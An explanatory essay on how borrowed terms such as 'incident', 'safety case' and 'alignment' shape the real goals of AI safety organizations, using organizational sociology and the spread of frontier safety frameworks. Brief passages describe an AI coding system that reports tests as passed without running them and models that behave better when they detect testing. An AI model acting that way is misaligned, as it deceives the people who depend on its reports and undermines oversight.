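# How borrowed vocabulary changes the goals of AI safety organizations

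## What it means for a borrowed word to change an organization's goals

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. The field is young and has borrowed much of its vocabulary. "Incident" comes from the people who keep software services running, "safety case" comes from industries such as nuclear power, and "agent" comes largely from economics.

Several kinds of organization use these words. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams that test models before release and study how they go wrong. Nonprofits do research, advise governments or campaign. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), test models on the public's behalf. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write the documents that auditors use to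 check a company's procedures. Deployers, such as banks with customer chatbots, put AI systems to use, whether or not they built them.

An AI safety organization sometimes adopts a new word at about the same time as its work changes. The word may have caused the change, it may be a label for something managers had already decided, or it may have little to do with the work.

### What comes with a borrowed word

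Academic fields often borrow terms from one another. Losee (1995), in *The Development and Migration of Concepts from Donor to Borrower Disciplines*, tracked terms from one literature to another by counting how often they occur. AI safety looks like what Losee calls a "borrower" discipline, which imports more concepts than it originates, rather than a "donor" discipline, which produces more than it borrows.

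Borrowed vocabulary here means a set of terms from another field, together with the examples, measures and remedies that usually go with them. For example, a hospital ward that starts to call a bed shortage an "incident" adopts a practice as well as a word if it also names someone to be on call, grades the severity of each shortage and writes a review afterward.

| Term | Source field | What usually comes with it |
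|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Machine learning; business | Curves that relate a model's performance to computing power and data; growth as the normal course of things |
| Agent | Economics | An actor with preferences who chooses among options; incentives and contracts as remedies |
| Incident | Software operations | Severity levels, an engineer on call, time to recovery, a written review |
| Red team | Military exercises; computer security | People who play the attacker; a list of weaknesses to fix |
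| Safety case | Nuclear power, rail and similar industries | A written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use; a reviewer who can reject it |
| Risk | Nuclear engineering; management standards | Probabilities and severities; a threshold above which someone must act |
| Security | Defense; computer security | An adversary; threat assessments, access controls, secrecy |

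An organization can borrow a term without adopting everything the term required in its original field. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace modern risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer. Starr distinguished estimating a risk, which technologists can do, from deciding how much of it people will accept, which in a democracy is not for technologists to settle. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations kept the terms "safety case" and "red-teaming" but redefined them, and never tied them to a publicly agreed threshold. Both work at the AI Now Institute and argue against hurried military use of AI, so their account of the industry's motives deserves some caution. The omission itself is easy to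 check, by seeing whether a policy names a level of risk at which the system must not run and whether someone outside the company had a say in that level.

Adopting the word "security" can narrow an organization's goals to risks that involve an attacker. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that English speakers use "safety" for things that may be faulty, such as aircraft, and "security" where they fear an attack. A model that malfunctions while running a water system is therefore a safety problem, since no attacker is involved. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) criticizes the many writers who ignore this distinction. Chinese uses *ānquán* for both, so an institute that worked in Chinese could move from accidents to attacks without changing its name.

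### Stated goals and operative goals

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) that understanding an organization requires looking at the goals reflected in its operating policies. He called these operative goals, meaning the goals an organization actually pursues, which an observer can infer from what it does. He distinguished them from official goals, the general purposes found in its charter, annual reports and public statements.

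*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) quotes Perrow's description of stated goals as "purposely vague and general" and adds that they usually offend nobody. An operative goal specifies where the money will come from and which other goals will go unfunded, so fewer people accept it. For example, "We want AI to benefit everyone" is a stated goal, while "We will move four engineers from the product to testing, and the autumn launch will slip" is much closer to an operative one.

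Strictly speaking, only individuals have goals, not groups of people. Richard Cyert and James March made this point in 1963, as the review *Organizational goals* recounts. "The organization's goal" is shorthand for a pattern in what its more powerful members decide, and an outsider can look for that pattern in four places.

The budget is the obvious sign of an organization's goals. It can mislead in AI, where computing is so expensive that a project with few people may cost more than one with many. Headcount corrects for this to some extent. Other signs are which measures reach the chief executive and whether anyone's pay or promotion depends on them. The most telling sign is what can stop a launch, because a delay costs money at once. If a failed test for dangerous behavior has held back a release, then preventing that behavior is an operative goal. A record with no delays is harder to interpret,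 because either the safety team has no power or nothing failed.

An organization's operative goals can change a lot without any new words in its official language. Perrow's 1963 history of a general hospital describes how control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators, while the official goals changed only gradually. Over the same period, the hospital went from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class patients, both Jewish and non-Jewish, and gave research more weight relative to teaching.

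Whether a change counts as a change of goal also depends partly on how broadly the goal is defined. When the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, took on other diseases besides polio, the sociologist David Sills saw a succession of goals. Someone who thought the goal had been medical research all along would have seen only a change of means. Similarly, if the goal of AI safety is "less harm from AI", almost any reshuffle of staff is a change of means, and no word could ever change the goal. It therefore helps to define goals more narrowly from the start, and for this subject the useful definition is the particular kind of harm or failure that people spend their days trying to prevent.

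Goals can also change without anyone choosing to change them. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), Robert Merton described how this happens. A bureaucracy depends on officials who follow rules, so it trains them to value the rules, and in time they follow a rule even when it defeats its purpose. Sociologists use the term goal displacement for when people start to pursue a means, such as a procedure or a target, instead of the end it served.

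Kerr describes an American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but rarely when they were overpaid, so new employees soon learned the informal norm, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Raises did nothing to correct this, since an outstanding worker got 5 percent and an ordinary one got 4 percent.

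Borrowed vocabulary can change an organization's goals because it often brings a measure with it. An organization that adopts the word "incident" is likely to adopt time to recovery as a measure too, and staff can shorten recovery without making failures rarer. But the count of complaints, backed by the pay scheme, misled the insurance clerks even though they had no new vocabulary. Anyone who argues that a word had an influence therefore has to show that it introduced the measure, or at least made the measure seem the natural one.

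### Three explanations and four tests

If an organization's wording and goals change together, the new word may have changed the goal: people hired for the term and measured what it suggested, and the work changed as a result. The goal may also have changed first. For example, a funder or new director may have wanted different work, and someone renamed the team after staff had begun it.

A borrowed word may also conceal whether an organization's goals have changed. The organization may have adopted the term and carried on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. Or its goals may have changed without outsiders noticing, because the new term is broad enough to cover work they would object to under its own name.

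Many AI terms have two senses, which makes them easy to use for concealment. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) gives "alignment" as one example. In policy talk it suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values. In technical work it usually means something narrower, such as training a model on people's recorded preferences between answers. A speaker can benefit from the first meaning and, if challenged, retreat to the second, which LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting". They consider it strategic even without an intent to deceive, provided that its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward the ambiguity. This approach suits the study of a whole field's language, but it leaves open what any particular manager was doing with a particular word.

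Four questions help to tell the explanations apart:

- **Which came first?** The date that matters is the date of the decision, which may be months before the announcement or the first transfer of staff.
- **Who chose the word, and why?** A name that researchers picked to describe their work is different evidence from one that a communications office picked before a funding round.
- **Did the work move with it?** Budget, headcount, measures and the power to stop a launch are the places to look.
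- **Did a similar organization under the same pressure keep the old word?** If its work moved just as far, the word probably did little.

Comparison with an organization that kept the old word is the strongest test and the hardest to carry out. Such an organization may be hard to find, because there are few leading AI companies and organizations in the same field tend to become similar, which sociologists call institutional isomorphism.

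This invented example shows how to apply the tests. A company has a ten-person alignment team, which studies whether models pursue aims their developers did not intend. On July 1 the company renames it the reliability team. Reliability work means making the product give fewer wrong answers and break down less often. The figures below give the number of people working on alignment, on reliability and on anything else, in that order.

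| Explanation | A year before | On July 1 | A year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word changed the goal | 8 / 2 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 7 / 0 |
| The goal changed first | 8 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 7 / 0 | 3 / 7 / 0 |
| The word conceals that nothing changed | 8 / 2 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| The word conceals a change | 8 / 2 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 6 |

If the new word caused the change, staffing should hold steady until July and then drift, and we should be able to see how the word caused the drift. For example, job advertisements might now ask for reliability engineers, so a researcher who wanted to study deceptive models applies elsewhere. If the goal changed first, five people had already moved by July, perhaps because customers were complaining about errors, and the name was changed later to match. If the name conceals a lack of change, the company's blog often mentions reliability, but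 staffing is the same as before. In the last row, six people have moved to making the product faster and cheaper to run, which an annual report could loosely call "reliability" but not "alignment".

Staffing figures can still mislead. If the managers decided in May to move five people in September, and chose the new name in between, the numbers would match the first row exactly even though the word caused nothing. Only a record of the May decision would show this. It also helps to look at a rival company whose customers complained as much but whose team kept the name "alignment". If that team also went from eight alignment researchers to three, customer complaints are the better explanation. If it still has eight, the word becomes a plausible cause, though two companies always differ in other ways. In a team of ten, a single resignation could account for a shift from eight to seven, so a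 change that small is not evidence that the organization's goals changed.

Both explanations can also be true at different times, with the word first reflecting a change and later keeping it in place. For example, a director moves five people to reliability work because of customer complaints and renames the team to match. Two years later the complaints have stopped, but the team still hires reliability engineers because that is what a reliability team does.

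### "AI safety" in plain meaning and in use

Researchers may use the term "AI safety" differently from how they would define it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the plain sense of the term, the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On this definition, work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation belongs to the field as fully as work on AI-assisted terrorism does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many researchers would agree if asked. But they borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a *manifest* concept, which people think they are applying, and an *operative* concept, which actually determines how they apply a word. They argue that the Safety Conception is only the manifest concept of AI safety.

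They find two narrower ideas of AI safety in use. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to disasters from future systems. In 2021, for example, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined machine learning safety "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The main reason given for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the subject, is that misaligned powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilization has faced. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, in which people identify hazards, estimate how likely each is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them.

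Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the label because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and which of them governments treat as experts. They imagine two papers that report similar experiments on present-day models, only one of which presents its results as a lesson about future, more capable systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that paper counts as safety research, and its writers will tend to be people who already accepted that narrower conception. Besides a change in how the term is used, they propose that AI companies not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams and that funders support work that never mentions catastrophe.

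They argue for the broad definition by comparing three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, the second does the same but counts only future catastrophes, and the third admits only engineering methods. The first community prevents the most harm. Some worry that catastrophic risks would then get less attention, and they answer that such work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it deserved to. The answer is fair, but the comparison nearly guarantees its result, because the first community is defined as choosing projects by the harm they prevent. A real community with a broad label might rank its projects by fashion or by what funders like, and a narrow label might protect unfashionable work.

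There is also less evidence of the mismatch in what organizations do than in what they say. Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely mostly on definitions, mission statements and forum posts, which in Perrow's terms are closer to stated goals than to operative ones. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found work on a wide range of risks across the whole life of AI systems. It concluded that the literature does not fit the picture of a field mainly concerned with existential risk. The two findings are compatible, because the review largely left out technical reports and online forums, the source of some of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's clearest examples, and because people may define a field narrowly while its journals publish broadly. Staff lists and grant records would be better evidence of operative goals than either kind of text.

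Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety", so there was no earlier period of broader use for the phrase to have narrowed from.

Khlaaf and Myers West want to reconnect "safety" to the engineering discipline it came from. They argue that a field that drops engineering methods keeps a reassuring word but loses the agreed threshold at which somebody has to refuse a system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree, because they think a field that insists on those methods will turn away people who could have prevented harm.

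## Why organizations in one field adopt the same words

Leading AI companies compete for customers and researchers, but their safety policies look much alike. Most list a few dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and name the protections the company must have in place before a model crosses it. This may simply be a good way to write a safety policy. Sociologists have studied such resemblances since the 1970s, mainly among hospitals, schools and charities, and have found several other reasons why organizations adopt the same forms and words.

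### Coercion, imitation and shared training

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that the pressure on organizations to become alike now comes mainly from the state and the professions, rather than from market competition that drives out the inefficient ones. They study organizational fields, meaning groups of organizations that deal with, fund, regulate and watch one another in one area of activity. They find that once a field has formed, managers acting rationally to change their organizations paradoxically make them more similar.

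"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organizations in a field more alike, and each can also spread vocabulary. *Coercive* pressure comes from organizations that others depend on, above all governments. A large funder can also exert it, for example by expecting every applicant to submit a "theory of change", which spreads the phrase. *Mimetic* pressure arises when managers are unsure what to do and imitate an organization that seems successful. Copying takes little effort and is easy to defend if things go wrong. *Normative* pressure comes from professional training. People who took the same courses and worked for the same few employers bring the same terms to each new job, and usually think of them as the correct terms.

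The 1983 article turned these ideas into a dozen hypotheses. For example, a field should become more uniform if its money comes from only a few sources. Organizations should also imitate each other more when they are unsure which methods achieve their goals, or when the goals themselves are ambiguous. A factory manager can try a borrowed method for a month and drop it if the number of defects doesn't fall, but a manager with nothing to count has to go by what other organizations do.

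AI safety meets both conditions. Its methods are uncertain because researchers have to show that something will not happen. A model that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one, and it may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) compares this task with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Alignment researchers have no accident statistics to calculate such a figure from, and the systems keep changing.

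AI safety methods get little outside checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28 percent. Even so, a manager who wants to know whether a safety method works will often have to rely on its inventors' claims.

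The goals are ambiguous too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's work suggests that researchers who accept a broad definition of AI safety may still apply a much narrower one. A company's "safety" team might be trying to prevent a catastrophe, an embarrassing answer or a lawsuit, and its members may disagree about which matters most.

### Words that make an organization look legitimate

Organizations can also adopt a form because outsiders expect it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) noted that earlier research had often found little connection between an organization's formal structure (its departments, job titles and written policies) and its daily work. If so, the need to coordinate work could not fully explain why organizations kept adding structure. They proposed that organizations adopt the forms that laws, courts and professional opinion treat as proper, and gain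 legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival whether or not those forms improve the work.

One of their examples is workplace safety. Once the public and the law take it seriously, a company needs safety rules and a safety department to avoid a charge of negligence, and "No Smoking" signs help even if nobody enforces them. Another is economic analysis, which can reassure investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe" it.

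Meyer and Rowan treat language as central to this process. If a manager says that the engineers will solve a problem, listeners are reassured without knowing who the engineers are or what they will do. An organization that describes itself in "legitimated vocabularies" benefits from the same trust, and people are more willing to fund it or work for it. An organization that invents its own terms has to explain itself each time, and critics can more easily call it negligent. Meyer and Rowan expected such conformity to matter most where outsiders find the product hard to judge, as with schools. A safety team's product is also very hard to judge, because it is harm that didn't occur.

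According to Meyer and Rowan, organizations resort to decoupling, or keeping their formal policies separate from their actual work, because looking proper can interfere with that work. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, studied large American corporations that came under pressure in the late 1980s to show that they had their managers under control. Many adopted programs to buy back their own shares. Over six years of data, some corporations carried out the programs, while others largely did not.

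In the share buyback case, the gap was between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to that kind of gap and too little to the gap between means and ends, which they consider more common and more consequential. In a gap between means and ends, people carry out the policy, but nobody can tell whether it serves the organization's purpose. Bromley and Powell expect organizations with this gap to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals.

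Suppose one AI company promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons and then skips the tests. It has decoupled policy from practice. Another company runs every test on schedule, but the tests are too easy to reveal the danger, so it has decoupled means from ends. An auditor who compares each company's conduct with its policy would find fault only with the first company.

A shared term can hide both a gap between plans and practice and a gap between practice and purpose. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) studied how charities used strategic planning, a practice from business. They drew a random sample from 7,106 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed the leaders of 200. Of these, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first, in some cases because a funder required it and in others because a board member or consultant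 suggested it. The documents they called strategic plans varied widely. Some charities never put their plans into practice, while others routinely followed plans that fitted poorly with the charity's purpose.

An organization's reasons for adopting a practice may also depend on when it adopts it. *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) examined total quality management, a method from manufacturing in which staff measure each step of their work and keep trying to improve it. The study combined a survey with archival records for more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tailored the method to their circumstances and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by using the standard version.

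This is good evidence that one label can stand for different things early and late in its spread, but weaker evidence that late adoption itself made the programs less useful. Nobody assigned hospitals to adopt early or late, and the early ones may have been better managed or had more waste to remove. Still, a similar pattern in AI safety would not be surprising, because the first companies to write a safety policy had to work out what would suit their own models, while later ones had a template.

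### How a company policy became a legal requirement

Frontier safety frameworks are a good case for these theories because they spread quickly and in public. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which protections dangerous AI capabilities require. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

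OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted a structure similar to Anthropic's but not Anthropic's name for it. This is slight evidence against the view that organizations adopt words and structures together. A likely reason is that using a competitor's title would have drawn attention to the competitor's lead, while adopting a similar structure would not have.

Even at this stage, companies faced pressure from government as well as pressure to imitate one another. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. It also issued a list of suggested practices, including "responsible capability scaling".

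At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. The promise had no legal force, but it was public and had a deadline. Shortly before the Paris summit, Meta published a Frontier AI Framework, Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework and Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework. By then "frontier" and "framework", both used in the Seoul text, had become standard in such titles.

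Legislators then made the document compulsory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to produce a "Safety and Security Framework". Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

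Here companies invented the form before government imposed it, although coercive pressure is usually pictured as starting with government. Meyer and Rowan noted that powerful organizations try to build their own procedures into the rules of society. Carmakers, for example, try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car, and their rivals then have to compete under those standards. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, partly on the grounds that it would make existing practices at leading companies mandatory. The law's vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that legislators and companies reached the same view independently, though this doesn't make it a bad law.

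SB 53 also discourages one kind of decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, by penalizing a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It doesn't address the other kind, the gap between practice and results, because the developer chooses its own thresholds and doesn't have to prove that the framework makes a catastrophe less likely. There is also some reason to expect developers to comply in form only. Bromley and colleagues cite research on the worldwide spread of stock exchanges, which found decoupling more likely where countries had adopted an exchange under coercion.

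In the most recent step, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to a December 2026 Reuters report. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

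"Auditor" and "internal controls" come from financial accounting, where auditors check against agreed standards. Bromley and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power's warning that a new unit for managing outside auditors is a first sign of decoupling. Several of the six companies have had safety teams for years, so promising to form one may change little there. An auditor could change more if it can publish findings the company dislikes.

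| Step | Main pressure | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | None clearly; the form was new | Ideas already common among safety researchers (normative) |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, December 2023 to May 2024 | Mimetic | The British government's request (coercive); staff with similar training (normative) |
| Seoul commitments and the policies that followed, May 2024 to February 2025 | Coercive, without legal force | Earlier frameworks to copy (mimetic) |
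| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, 2025 | Coercive | Companies' influence on the rules; legislators copying one another (mimetic) |
| White House accord, September to December 2026 | Coercive, without legal force | Standard practice among auditors (normative) |

Normative pressure is not the main pressure at any step, perhaps because it is the hardest to assign a date to. A summit has a closing day, but nobody records when a student starts to think of "alignment" as the natural word for a problem.

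### How training and funding spread a vocabulary

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions to describe how AI safety passes on its ideas. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

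People can learn a field's vocabulary before they work in it. An imaginary computer science student, for example, joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. When a company that builds language models hires the student, no manager has to teach the vocabulary. The student then spends evenings reading forum posts on how to make the models safer. Forecasts and prizes can also spread vocabulary, since someone who wants to predict the arrival of "artificial general intelligence", or win money for solving an "alignment" problem, has to accept the organizer's definition first.

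Ahmed and colleagues show that these channels exist and that members of the community have moved into companies, universities and policy organizations. But they deliberately studied only this community, so it is hard to say whether its career advice and forums produce more uniform language than, for example, medical school does.

Concentrated funding probably adds to the effect, as DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis about sources of money would predict. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. The same few donors pay for much of the training. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold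 in three years.

People also move between the organizations that write and test safety policies. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, came from the companies that build them. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later joined the US government's AI testing center. Organizations that share staff like this can end up with similar policies without reading one another's.

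The term "mechanistic interpretability" shows how funding and training can help a label spread. It refers to efforts to work out how a neural network computes its answers by examining its internal parts. Researchers in natural language processing had long done related work under other names. Some of them adopted the new term, and two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, explained why in a passage quoted by Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Others complained that newcomers ignored the older conferences and kept rediscovering known methods. The label seems to have affected which earlier research people read, as well as what they called their own work.

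Shared training can also keep two vocabularies separate. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out that safety and ethics researchers often use different words for related problems. When people cannot see how a model reaches its decisions, ethics researchers talk about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability". When discussing human supervision, ethics researchers talk about "accountability" and safety researchers about "scalable oversight". The remedies also differ, since "accountability" leads to questions about which person or institution is legally responsible, while "scalable oversight" leads to technical methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

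To measure the separation between safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, only 9.5 percent contained keywords from both lists. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two communities. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one community rose to 90.7 percent.

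The 83.1 percent figure probably overstates how much the two groups avoid each other. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who have written only with each other will always get the same label, whatever they think of the other community. One of the study's statistical checks shuffles the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the effect. Roytburg and Miller also found that 51 percent of the authors on the map had used keywords from both lists. And they left out preprints and forums, where safety researchers publish much of their work. So the study is strong evidence that few conference papers combine the two vocabularies, but weaker evidence that few researchers know both.

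### Imitation or learning

Organizations in a field may also become similar because they learn from each other what works. If five hospitals start requiring handwashing between patients and infections fall, a sixth that follows them is trying to reduce infections, not keep up appearances. Organizations may also arrive at the same answer separately because they face the same problem. Both explanations are plausible for AI companies, which build similar models and worry about similar misuse.

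Scholars have tended to favor imitation as the explanation. Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein (1999) reviewed how articles in leading journals had used DiMaggio and Powell's theory and found that researchers invoked mimetic pressure far more often than coercive or normative pressure, even when the evidence also fit those explanations. Typically, a researcher would show that organizations adopted a practice after others in their field had done so and conclude that the later adopters had imitated the earlier ones. But a regulator's demand or a shared professional education could produce the same sequence. Mizruchi and Fein suggested that imitation was popular partly because it suited the prevailing interests of organization scholars, which would mean that the scholars were also under pressure to conform to their field.

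Their criticism applies directly to the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after Anthropic's. The order of publication is consistent with imitation, but also with the British government's request and the movement of staff. Internal drafts would help distinguish these explanations, particularly any that predate Anthropic's policy.

A related mistake is to use the similarity between organizations to explain itself. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers wrote as if isomorphism, the term for this similarity, caused practices to spread, when in the original theory it was the result of their spreading. Saying that "AI companies adopted frameworks because of isomorphism" therefore explains nothing without identifying the regulator, rival or training program responsible.

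The theory can also lead researchers to overlook differences. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that for thirty years researchers focused on convergence and neglected how institutions grow apart. AI safety has examples of both. Meta published a framework after Seoul but refused to sign the EU code, and safety and ethics researchers have kept separate terms for problems they share.

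Companies that are learning, rather than imitating, should keep the parts of a policy that prove useful and drop the rest, which requires some feedback. AI companies get plenty of feedback on how long a test takes, what it costs and whether two teams get the same result from it, but almost none on whether a given threshold has prevented a catastrophe. Learning is therefore a reasonable explanation for similar testing procedures, but a much weaker one for similar thresholds.

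## How a new word can change what people notice, measure and reward

A safety team may adopt a word because a regulator requires it, a rival uses it or its researchers learned it at university. Whatever the reason, the word changes the organization's operative goals only if it affects which problems staff notice, how they measure progress and whom managers promote.

### The chain from word to reward

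Suppose a company sells an AI system that writes and tests software, and the system reports that a program passed every test, although it never ran the tests. The engineer who finds the false report has to classify it. She could call it "hallucination", a medical term that AI developers use for confident false statements, or "deception".

A new word puts a case in a category, and people then think of typical examples of that category and the remedies that suit them. Managers who want to know whether a remedy works choose a measure, then write job descriptions for people who can improve results on it. When the next budget is set, those people have results to show.

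| Step | If staff call it "hallucination" | If staff call it "deception" |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Factual mistakes | Attempts to hide something |
| Typical example | A citation to a court case that doesn't exist | A model that cheats at a task and conceals it |
| Remedy | Better access to sources; training to admit doubt | Tests of whether the model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved |
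| Measure | Share of wrong answers to a set of factual questions | Share of reports that contradict the record of what the system did |
| Job | Engineer who improves accuracy | Researcher who studies what models are trying to do |
| Reward | Promotion for lowering the error rate | Promotion for exposing concealed failures |

Suppose the company chooses "hallucination". A year later, the error rate on its factual questions has fallen from 12 percent to 6, and the company promotes the engineers responsible. The system may still make as many false reports about its own tests as before, because none of the questions are about its own work. The other heading could also mislead the company, since its researchers might spend the year looking for hidden aims in a system that had only lost track of what it had done.

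Causation can also run the other way, with existing jobs influencing the choice of word. A company that already employs ten accuracy engineers may file the false report under "hallucination" because it has people who know how to deal with hallucinations.

*Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940), by the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, helps explain why the accepted vocabulary might matter in a budget meeting. Mills treated motives as justifications that people claim for themselves and attribute to others, rather than as inner impulses. Vocabularies of motive differ between times and settings, and they compete with and replace one another.

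For example, a researcher who wants to delay a launch by a month has to give a reason that colleagues will accept. If the accepted reasons are about customers, the researcher will say that customers might leave, whatever the real worry is. That alone changes only what people say. But people also tend to plan projects they know how to defend, so they may never propose a study that has no bearing on customers. This effect on planning is an inference from Mills's idea, and it could change an operative goal.

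Jeffrey Loewenstein, William Ocasio and Candace Jones (2012) offered a way to describe a vocabulary precisely enough to see it change. They use "vocabulary structure" to mean how often people use each word, which words they use together, and which examples they connect with a word.

Counting how often a word appears would miss much of this change, because a word's meaning can shift while its frequency stays the same. Suppose a company's internal memos contain "safety" 400 times in each of two years. In the first year, the word appears near "catastrophic" 120 times and near "customer" 40 times. In the second year, those figures are reversed. The training course for new staff used to illustrate "safety" with a model that helps someone make a weapon, and now uses a chatbot that insults a shopper, so new staff will learn the later meaning.

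*Vocabularies of Organizing*, a working paper on the same subject, sets out five principles by which specialized vocabularies shape thought and action in organizations. The two that matter most here are that words direct attention selectively and that organizations build words into their practices. These principles are theoretical, and the tests of them come from other researchers.

### Renaming a game

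Psychologists and economists have tested the start of the chain with games played for small sums of money. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had 48 male American college students play seven rounds of a game. The rules and payoffs were the same for everyone, but some students heard it called the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game". Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game. Peers had picked the students as likely or unlikely to cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected.

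The experiment had the same result with 40 trainee pilots in Israel, who played a "Bursa Game" (after the word for a stock exchange) or a "Kommuna Game". The trainees expected more cooperation from one another in the Kommuna Game. Their flight instructors, who only predicted what the trainees would do, expected no difference. A separate group of college students also underestimated how much the name would matter. So a manager's feeling that a new name is trivial isn't good evidence that it is, at least if the manager won't be working under it.

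Later experiments have been less consistent. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists eleven experiments on labels in games of this kind, including an early version of the Wall Street study. In seven, people cooperated more under the friendlier name, but the paper records a clearly significant result for only two of these, the 2004 study and a much larger one from 2012. In three others, people cooperated less under the name "Community", by 8.9 percentage points in one case. In the last, they contributed slightly less to a game labeled "Tax Avoidance" than to one without a label. Studies that compared a label with no label generally found no significant effect, so much of the difference may depend on comparing two strongly contrasting words.

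The review team also ran an experiment with 188 people in Zurich. In groups of four, each person had 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. The game was called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". The name made no significant difference when people made a single decision, but over ten rounds, with new groups each time, they gave more in the "Community Game".

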